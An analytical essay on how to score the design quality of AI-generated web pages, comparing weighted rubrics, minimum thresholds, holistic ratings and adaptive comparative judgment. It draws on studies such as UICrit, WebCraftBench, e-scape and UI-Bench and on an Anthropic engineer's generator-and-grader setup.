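Sub-scores in design data often correlate so strongly that their weights matter little. In UICrit, aesthetics and usability correlated at 0.875, so a composite that doubles the weight of aesthetics would correlate at 0.99 with one that doubles the weight of usability. In WebCraftBench, where the judges scored looks from screenshots and usability from a record of use, the correlation across single apps was only 0.36, and the two composites would correlate at 0.90. The halo effect may therefore explain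 some of the apparent safety of equal weights in design.

Equal weights also depend on other conditions, and design criteria don't always meet them:

- The scores must be on comparable scales. FigmaEval's dimensions aren't, as their standard deviations show, though standardizing them before averaging gives the same order of all eleven models as averaging the raw percentages.
- A higher score must always be better. The amount of empty space would fail this test because a page can have too little or too much. A criterion for whether the empty space suits the content passes.
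- The value of one criterion must not depend on the others. This is where page B fails, because good color adds very little if the booking form doesn't work.
- The criteria must not pull against each other. The six FigmaEval dimensions all correlate positively across models, but a rubric that scored both restraint and visual richness might not meet this condition.

Dawes's judges were predicting grades and diagnoses, outcomes that didn't depend on their opinions. If designers' overall choices are the ground truth, the designers can't be wrong in the same way. His results therefore support equal weights as a practical default, but they don't show that an equal-weight composite measures design better than a designer's choice does. Data on completed bookings could test that for the repair shop, at least for usability.

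### What overall marks reward

Experts' stated weights may also differ from the ones they use. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (Tomas et al., 2019) studied 3,436 exam essays in a science department at a British university. Markers gave each essay an overall mark as usual and also rated it from "Fail" to "Excellent" on seven criteria. Three experienced lecturers had written down beforehand how much they expected each criterion to count. The researchers predicted the overall marks with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and calculated how much each criterion contributed to the predictions. The table shows the results for third-year essays.

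| Criterion | Expected weight | Weight estimated from marks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reflection | 30% | 15% |
| Development of the argument | 30% | 16% |
| Descriptions and explanations of concepts | 20% | 25% |
| Relevance and range of literature | 15% | 27% |
| Citations in the text | 5% | 8% |
| Use of scientific language | 0% | 6% |
| Structure of sentences and paragraphs | 0% | 3% |

Tomas and colleagues had expected critical thinking to matter most, and to matter more in the third year than in the second, but knowledge contributed most in both years. The department later switched to calculating marks from the criteria, and the team reports that markers trusted a formula based on the estimated weights.

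The estimates don't establish that the markers undervalued critical thinking. They are closer to effective weights than to stated ones, so a criterion on which most essays get the same rating will look unimportant even if markers care about it a lot. Several criteria also correlated above 0.7, which makes it hard to separate their contributions to the overall mark. The same person gave both the overall mark and the ratings, so a halo effect is possible.

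Tomas and colleagues also fitted single decision trees, which split first on whether the literature was at least "Good" and then on whether the explanations were at least "Satisfactory". They take this as evidence that markers don't simply add up criteria, but it is weak evidence because a decision tree describes even a straight-line relationship as a series of cut-offs. A better test would compare how accurately a weighted sum and a formula with thresholds predict new marks.

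Researchers could run the same comparison with interfaces by asking designers for their weights and then estimating a second set from their choices. If nobody has scored the criteria, software might estimate the sub-scores. In *Explaining Holistic Essay Scores in Comparative Judgment Assessments*, De Vrindt, Bouwer and colleagues (2025) predicted essays' rubric scores moderately well from features of the text. They used the predictions to explain overall scores derived from pairwise comparisons, though with some biases.

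### When a minimum is better than a weight

Thresholds solve the problem of page B, but they let one judgment decide the whole score. In WebDevJudge's tests, the model that clicked through live pages wrongly failed about 30% of working features. If such a judge controlled a gate on the booking form, it would give 0 to about three in ten pages whose form works. A cap would reduce the effect of a wrong verdict, since a page whose main function is judged broken might still get up to 2 out of 5. People should check failures at the gate by hand where they can.

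A gate also won't always match people's preferences. Liu and colleagues compared their system with human choices on 197 pairs of apps. Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the system and the human choice disagreed on one. The person preferred a polished game that crashes soon after launch to a plainer Sudoku that works. As Liu and colleagues note, the vote alone doesn't show how the person weighed looks against reliability. A designer might still reject the game, and a benchmark meant to measure working interfaces should too. In this case, a rule fixed in advance is better than a weight fitted to votes.

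Close scores are a more common source of disagreement. The system matched people's choices on 85.3% of pairs, and 24 of its 29 disagreements involved apps whose overall scores differed by less than half a standard unit. Different weights could reverse the order of many of those pairs but would reverse very few of the others.

### Whose preferences the weights should follow

Fitted weights reflect the preferences of whoever made the choices, and opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose half the designers prefer dense pages, with a weight of +1 on density, and half prefer sparse ones, with a weight of −1. When one page is a point denser than the other, the first group chooses the denser page 73% of the time and the second group 27%. Together they choose it half the time, so the fitted weight on density is 0 even though every designer cares about it.

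One remedy is to fit separate weights for each designer. Each designer in DesignPref judged 600 pairs, which by Dawes's rule would be enough for six criteria, but the screens have no criterion scores to weight. Personal weights suit a tool that serves one designer, but a public benchmark needs a single ranking, and its developers have to decide whose view it represents before they collect votes. For the repair shop, the best choice of raters would be people who might book a repair there, with designers judging faults that customers notice only by their effects.

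Even the label "human preference" can hide this decision. In WebCraftBench's test, six annotators reviewed the original votes and corrected any they considered irresponsible, so the final labels partly reflect these annotators' standards. *WebCoderBench*'s weights come from an industrial partner, whose priorities may differ from those of the people who use the apps.

Dawes describes a case where people disagreed about weights but still reached a decision. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more effectively, and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders, so the researchers weighted them equally. This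 led to a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it.

All but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any reasonable weights would have picked one of those eight, which made the compromise easier than it sounds. Design teams can use the same procedure, first removing any design that another design beats on every criterion. If the ranking of the remaining designs changes under weights that different designers would accept, the benchmark should report a tie or show both rankings.

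### Whether weights should change with the type of page

There is little direct evidence on how much the weights should change from one type of design to another, although it seems obvious that functionality should count for more on a booking form than on a poster-like landing page. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026) estimated how different features of an infographic affect people's preferences. It suggests that color and the type of graphic might matter more for neutral topics such as rainfall, but this remains a hypothesis because the study tested only one topic, an unemployment rate of 50%, and two colors.

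Effective weights can change between page types even if the stated weights stay the same. Huang and colleagues found larger differences between models on dashboards, product details and transaction screens than on onboarding screens, which often have one message and one main action. If layout scores also vary more on dashboards, layout will have more influence there.

Fitting separate weights for every page type quickly increases the number of comparisons needed. Six criteria and four page types make 24 weights, which by Dawes's rule would need at least 360 to 480 comparisons. With fewer, it is safer to fit one common set of weights and let each page type differ from it only as far as the data clearly require.

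WebCraftBench takes the simpler approach of keeping the weights of its three main dimensions the same for a game and an office tool, but each request has its own list of 2 to 77 requirements for raters to check. A booking site can have a requirement that customers receive a confirmation, while a poster-like page has requirements about its text and images. Developers who want different weights for different pages should publish them before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could choose the weights that put their preferred model first.

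## Whether rubrics miss the quality of the whole

A minimum score for functionality stops good looks from making up for a broken booking form. Critics of rubrics object more broadly that no sum of separate scores can capture coherence, originality or fit to purpose, because these depend on how a design's elements work together.

### Where addition fails

Suppose the repair shop can choose between a hand-lettered typeface and a plain one, and between a bright palette and a muted one. Designers like hand lettering with bright colors and the plain typeface with muted colors, but dislike both mixtures. If *T* is the points for a typeface and *C* the points for a palette, a sum that matches their preferences must satisfy:

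*T*(hand-lettered) + *C*(bright) > *T*(hand-lettered) + *C*(muted)

*T*(plain) + *C*(muted) > *T*(plain) + *C*(bright)

Canceling the typeface in each line leaves *C*(bright) > *C*(muted) and *C*(muted) > *C*(bright), which can't both be true. Different weights don't help.

A formula could give extra points for particular combinations of criteria, but it would need a lot of data. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a weight for each pair would bring the total to estimate from six to 21. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 observations per score, that takes 315 to 420 observations. A rubric with 22 criteria would have 253 weights and need about 3,800 to 5,100 observations.

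The example is a weaker objection to rubrics than it seems, because raters score typography as it appears on the page. A designer can give the hand lettering a 5 on the bright page and a 2 on the muted one, and the sum will then rank the pages correctly. But the typography score then partly reflects the color, so the criteria are less separate than they appear from their names.

Originality and fit to purpose raise a different problem because neither depends on the page alone. A layout that was original last year may be a cliché once a hundred other repair shops have copied it, and a page can suit commuters but not racing cyclists. A rubric can include both qualities, but raters then need to see other shops' pages and a full brief.

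### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Sadler (2009) set out this objection in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He was writing about university coursework with no single right answer, including studio and design work, and excluded technical tasks whose quality depends only on measurable performance, such as speed and correctness.

He argues that any list of criteria is only a sample of the possible criteria. Lists for essays usually have 6 to 12, but he once assembled more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. A marker may therefore find that the quality that sets a piece of work apart isn't on the list. Markers who promised to use only the listed criteria then have to ignore that quality or break their promise. Some qualities may also be impossible to put into words, even for people who recognize them reliably.

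Sadler's other main argument is that criteria interact, so a strength in one may matter more or less depending on the rest. Six criteria can be combined in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups. A marker who judges the whole work can allow for these interactions, although Sadler admits that it isn't clear how many a person can process. Markers may also think that one outstanding quality is enough for the top grade, which a sum of separate scores doesn't allow.

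He says markers sometimes find a work brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Some then adjust the separate scores until the total matches their overall view. This is another reason to collect composite scores from one set of designers and overall scores from another.

Sadler proposes a strict test for a list of criteria. It passes if nobody can find outstanding work that fails to excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. A benchmark team could look for such cases among the pages where rubric totals and designers' overall ratings differ most. Many of the differences would be noise, however, because

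observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of composite × reliability of overall rating)

With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.50, the two scores would correlate at only 0.59 even if they measured the same quality. Several new designers should therefore rate the disputed pages again. If the gap remains, the rubric has probably missed something.

Sadler's evidence can't show how often rubric scores and overall judgments disagree. He drew his observations from conversations with academics and says it matters that the discrepancies exist, not how common they are. Their existence is enough to show that the two methods aren't interchangeable in principle, but a benchmark developer also needs to know whether they disagree on one page in ten or one in a thousand.

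Sadler concludes that holistic judgment can give the truer grade because it can take more into account. But a rater who is free to consider everything can also consider things that shouldn't count. Sadler himself notes that markers are influenced by the work they have just read, become stricter or more lenient over a long session, and let their knowledge of a student affect the grade. He thinks traditional holistic grading isn't good enough either, and he asks for research into better versions of it.

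### Making coherence a criterion

The obvious reply is to add coherence to the rubric. AUV-Bench partly does this by scoring the consistency of components and of visual style. But consistency is narrower than coherence, since a page can use one typeface, one blue and one button style throughout and still look like a collection of template parts.

Sadler objects that an "overall assessment" criterion counts the other criteria twice. This isn't always harmful. Suppose a rubric has six ordinary criteria with an average of *m*, and a seventh for the whole page. Raters score the seventh at *m* + *u*, where *u* is whatever the combination adds or takes away. With equal weights, the composite is

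*S* = (6*m* + *m* + *u*) / 7 = *m* + *u*/7

The double counting is harmless because the six ordinary criteria keep the same influence relative to each other. But *u*, the reason for adding the whole-page criterion, gets only a seventh of the weight. A page with 4 on all six ordinary criteria and 2 for the whole scores 3.71, so it ranks above a page with 3.5 on all seven. The whole-page criterion would need more than 25% of the weight to reverse that order, and at 100% the rubric becomes a holistic rating.

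Adding a coherence criterion to a rubric brings back holistic judgment, because raters can't score coherence by inspecting one part at a time. If they could, the criterion wouldn't answer the objection that rubrics miss the quality of the whole. But a separate coherence score is still useful, because readers can see how much it changed the total and rubric developers can attach example pages to each level of the score.

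Coherence might turn out to be the same thing as overall quality. Researchers could test this by having one group of designers rate coherence and another rate overall quality, then correcting the correlation between the two sets of ratings for unreliability. If the corrected correlation were close to 1, the rubric might as well use overall quality instead. Naming a criterion also doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on it. In AUV-Bench, designers agreed no more on visual style consistency than on the average criterion.

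### Anthropic's design grader

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a grader that takes this approach. One AI agent builds a web page, and another opens it in a browser, explores it, scores it and writes a critique. The first agent then improves the page or starts again in a different style. Each run went through 5 to 15 versions and took up to four hours.

Both agents had the same four criteria:

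- **Design quality:** the page holds together as "a coherent whole" instead of looking like an assortment of parts, and its colors, typography, layout and images give it a distinct mood and identity.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices, not template layouts, library defaults or patterns typical of AI, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** the page gets the basics right, including type hierarchy, spacing, color harmony and contrast.
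- **Functionality:** users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks.

The engineer emphasized design quality and originality because Claude, the model behind both agents, already did well on craft and functionality but tended to make bland pages. The engineer set the grader's standards with examples whose detailed scores matched the engineer's own preferences. Much of the standard for a "coherent whole" may therefore come from the examples rather than the wording of the criterion.

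One run suggests that a rubric can leave room for unusual work. The task was to make a website for a Dutch art museum, and the ninth version was a polished, dark, fairly predictable landing page. The tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional room where visitors see art on the walls and move between galleries through doorways. The engineer had not seen such a creative leap from a single attempt. However, this is a single run, chosen because it was notable, and the engineer's enthusiasm doesn't show that museum visitors could find practical information such as opening hours.

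The scores generally rose from version to version before leveling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. This could mean that the rubric missed something, or it could happen by chance once quality stops improving. If the last five versions were equally good, the engineer would pick the final one as the best of the five only a fifth of the time.

This is one engineer's account, without a controlled comparison. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were better than pages made without the criteria, so the criteria seem to have helped as instructions. The account can't show how much the grading added. A proper test would use the same briefs with and without the grader, and have designers choose between the results without knowing which was which.

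### How optimizing against a rubric can narrow designs

The engineer at Anthropic also found that phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" unexpectedly made the pages look more alike. A human rater might read that phrase as a general demand for excellence, but a generator can treat it as a description of a style.

Narrowing can happen even without such a phrase. Suppose designers like dense and sparse pages equally, but a rubric scores sparse ones half a standard deviation higher on average. A generator makes 16 pages of each kind, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring page. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, that page will be sparse about 75% of the time. The developer then trains the generator on pages chosen this way until its output has the same mix, with 24 sparse pages and 8 dense ones. The next page chosen will be sparse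 about 90% of the time, even though designers like dense pages just as much.

Any score with a systematic preference can narrow the range of outputs, including one learned from overall votes. With a rubric, people can at least read the criteria and look for the preference. An originality criterion may slow the narrowing, but it can also create a new formula. For example, if the grader penalizes purple gradients, every page may avoid them in the same way.

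The engineer's report about "museum quality" is direct but gives no figures for how similar the pages became. *UI-Bench* describes similar-looking output from the weaker AI design tools it tested, with the same generic blue buttons and repeated grids of cards. Optimization against a rubric is one possible cause, and shared templates are another. To test whether optimization makes pages more alike, researchers could generate 50 pages for one brief before optimization and 50 after, then ask people how similar random pairs from each set look. They would need to measure preference separately, because pages can become more alike and better at the same time.

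### Judging whole portfolios by comparison

Asking raters only about the whole is a more direct way to assess it. Kimbell, in *The National and the Local*, says design assessment moved away from this because people expected separate criteria to make marks more reliable and wanted to show students what to improve. Comparative judgment is meant to achieve reliability without separate criteria by building a scale from many pairwise comparisons.

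The best-documented trial on design work here is e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how students at 17 schools each spent seven hours on the same design task, producing 357 digital portfolios of drawings, photographs, text, sound and video. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers at the trial schools, made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs.

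The project could use so few comparisons because the software chose the pairs adaptively. In the first four rounds, it matched portfolios with similar numbers of wins, as in a chess tournament. After that, it looked for pairs in which one portfolio was about twice as likely to win as the other. Judges find these choices easier than choices between evenly matched portfolios, and little information is lost. The information from a comparison is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one portfolio wins. This is highest, at 0.25, when the two are equally likely to win. At two to one it is 0.22, or about 90% of the maximum.

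After 17 rounds, the spread of the portfolios on the scale was 4.45 times the average uncertainty about each one. The reliability was therefore

1 − (1 / 4.45)² = 0.95

This describes the whole ranking, built from about 19 comparisons per portfolio, not agreement between two judges.

Some judges made the same complaint about criteria as Sadler. One said that the outcome of a design project is often better than any of its parts. Another was frustrated when excellent work didn't meet an exam board's criteria. They also found comparison faster, and fairer because many people judged each portfolio. However, most of the judges had taken part in the trial and the others had followed it closely, so they may have viewed comparison more favorably than outsiders would.

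Kimbell's earlier essay, *Holism and the Challenge of Teachers' Judgement*, explains why teachers rank their own classes so accurately. They know the students well, and they compare one student's work directly with another's instead of with abstract criteria. Designers rating unfamiliar web pages can also compare them directly, but they lack the prior knowledge that teachers have of their students.

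### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

The reported reliability of 0.95 is probably too high. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability above 0.8 even when judges choose at random.

Such a result can arise because early luck affects later pairings. A portfolio that wins its first few comparisons by chance is then paired with others that also won. After that it wins about half the time, but the model rates its opponents as strong and so keeps it near the top. Unlucky portfolios are mostly compared with each other and stay near the bottom. Few comparisons between the two groups are left to reveal the mistake.

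*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) found the same inflation with real judges and English essays. Kimbell also reports checks in which two panels judged the same work. If two panels are equally reliable and value the same things, the correlation between their rankings estimates their reliability.

| Work judged | Reported reliability | Check |
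|---|---|---|
| English essays | 0.97 | 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset |
| Essays on the theory of knowledge | 0.95 | 0.64 correlation between two panels |
| Mathematics, first study | About 0.9 | 0.86 correlation between two panels |
| Mathematics, second study | About 0.9 | 0.87 correlation between two panels |

The inflation was small for mathematics but large for the theory-of-knowledge essays, where standards may have differed more between panels. Design work could resemble either, and a second panel for the e-scape portfolios would have shown which.

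The software's developers later proposed less extreme pairing, with odds of at least about 4.5 to one. Bramley agreed that this would remove the inflation after about 15 rounds and give a trustworthy reliability above 0.9 after about 20. The e-scape trial used much closer pairs and stopped after 17 rounds. Adaptive pairing isn't worth using for a small set of pages. Twenty rounds on twenty landing pages would take 200 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair once would take only 190.

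### Whether comparison itself improves the judgments

Comparative judgment succeeds partly because it collects many judgments of each piece of work. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the effect of having many judgments from the effect of comparing. They used 150 English essays that judges had compared in random pairs and that 17 other examiners had marked. For each comparison, they looked up one examiner's marks for the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner.

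These artificial comparisons predicted the students' other English results about as well as the real ones did. Real comparisons predicted those results better than one ordinary mark did, but adjusting the marks for each examiner's strictness and use of the scale removed almost half of that advantage, or all of it when the comparisons used adaptive pairing.

This counts against the idea that holistic comparison captures something ordinary marking misses, at least for these essays. It isn't decisive, because the other English results also came from marking schemes and might have missed the same qualities. The examiners also hadn't scored separate criteria and added them up, as designers do with a rubric.

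Comparing the essays took about 23 minutes per essay, enough time to mark each one three times the ordinary way, at an estimated 7 minutes per mark. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, and each essay was in an average of 13.4 comparisons.

### UI-Bench's question about clients

*UI-Bench* applied holistic comparison to websites. It invited 194 professionals, about two-thirds of them self-described designers, to compare sites that ten AI tools had made from 30 briefs. The professionals had to view each site in full before voting, didn't know which tool had made it, and couldn't call a tie. They cast 4,075 votes on one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

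The wording is meant to make experts judge by professional standards instead of personal taste, and it covers fit to purpose without a separate criterion. It may also discourage originality. A designer might admire an experimental page for the repair shop but deliver the conventional one because the client is less likely to reject it. The brief is also vague, so two experts could vote differently because they imagined different clients.

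The researchers chose pairwise voting partly because earlier studies had reported reliabilities of about 0.95 to 0.97. One of these, *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays, but that figure is probably inflated because the study used adaptive pairing. *UI-Bench* also chose its pairs partly from previous results, and its published results don't include how often two experts picked the same site.

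The votes separate the top tool, Orchids, which won 67.5% of its comparisons, from the last, Replit, which won 38.9%. But six of the ten tools fell between 45.8% and 54.8%, so the holistic votes leave the order of the middle tools as uncertain as it is in FigmaEval's ranking. The votes also don't show why a site lost. A team that wanted to improve its tool would still need comments or separate scores, which is Kimbell's second reason for having criteria.

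### Ranking, commenting, sketching and revising

Designers can also express a view of the whole by changing the design. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) had 21 designers at a large technology company try four kinds of feedback on AI-generated screens, for about ten minutes each: choosing the better of two screens, writing comments, marking and commenting on areas of a screen, and editing the screen in design software.

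To make the results comparable, the researchers converted all the feedback into pairs of screens, with one screen in each pair marked as preferred. For direct edits, the pair was the original screen and the designer's version. For comments and marked areas, a language model made the second screen by changing the original as the designer had suggested. Six members of the research team judged which screen in each pair was better, without knowing which one the feedback favored. The researchers then used each kind of feedback to train a model that generates screens, and the same six people compared the results.

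| Feedback | Examples collected | Team and designer preferred the same screen | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worse, with the lowest result |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No clear gain |
| Comments on marked areas | 181 | 63.6% | Largest gain |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Gain |

The agreement figures don't show that designers agree more when they edit than when they choose. In the first row, both screens had passed an automatic quality filter, so obvious differences were rare. That may be why agreement was lower than the 62.4% in DesignPref. In the last row, one screen was a professional's attempt to improve the other, which should make the choice easier. The figures for comments also depend on how well the language model carried out vague requests such as improving the hierarchy.

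The training results are more useful. Training on 181 examples of comments on marked areas improved the generator, while training on 1,063 overall choices made it worse. But each version of the generator appeared in only about 135 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly eight points. The six researchers who checked the pairs also judged the results, and they may share a taste that other designers don't.

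Wu and colleagues suspect that rigid rubrics were one reason for the noisy labels in earlier studies. Their results don't support this, since the overall choices involved no rubric and had the lowest agreement. The largest gain came from feedback about particular areas, such as a request to make some text larger, which is some evidence against the view that splitting a design into parts loses what matters. Direct edits fit that view better, because a designer can change several elements together and check the result as a whole. Each edit took almost three and a half minutes, though, and the study collected only 64.

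When designers disagree about how to fix a problem, edits can also record each solution without ranking them. If the total price is hard to notice on a checkout screen, one designer might put it in a stronger color and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. The training data can include both edits as improvements on the original, whereas a vote between them would mark one as worse. The reward model still gives each screen a single number, so developers who train on edits also need to check whether the generator keeps producing both solutions.
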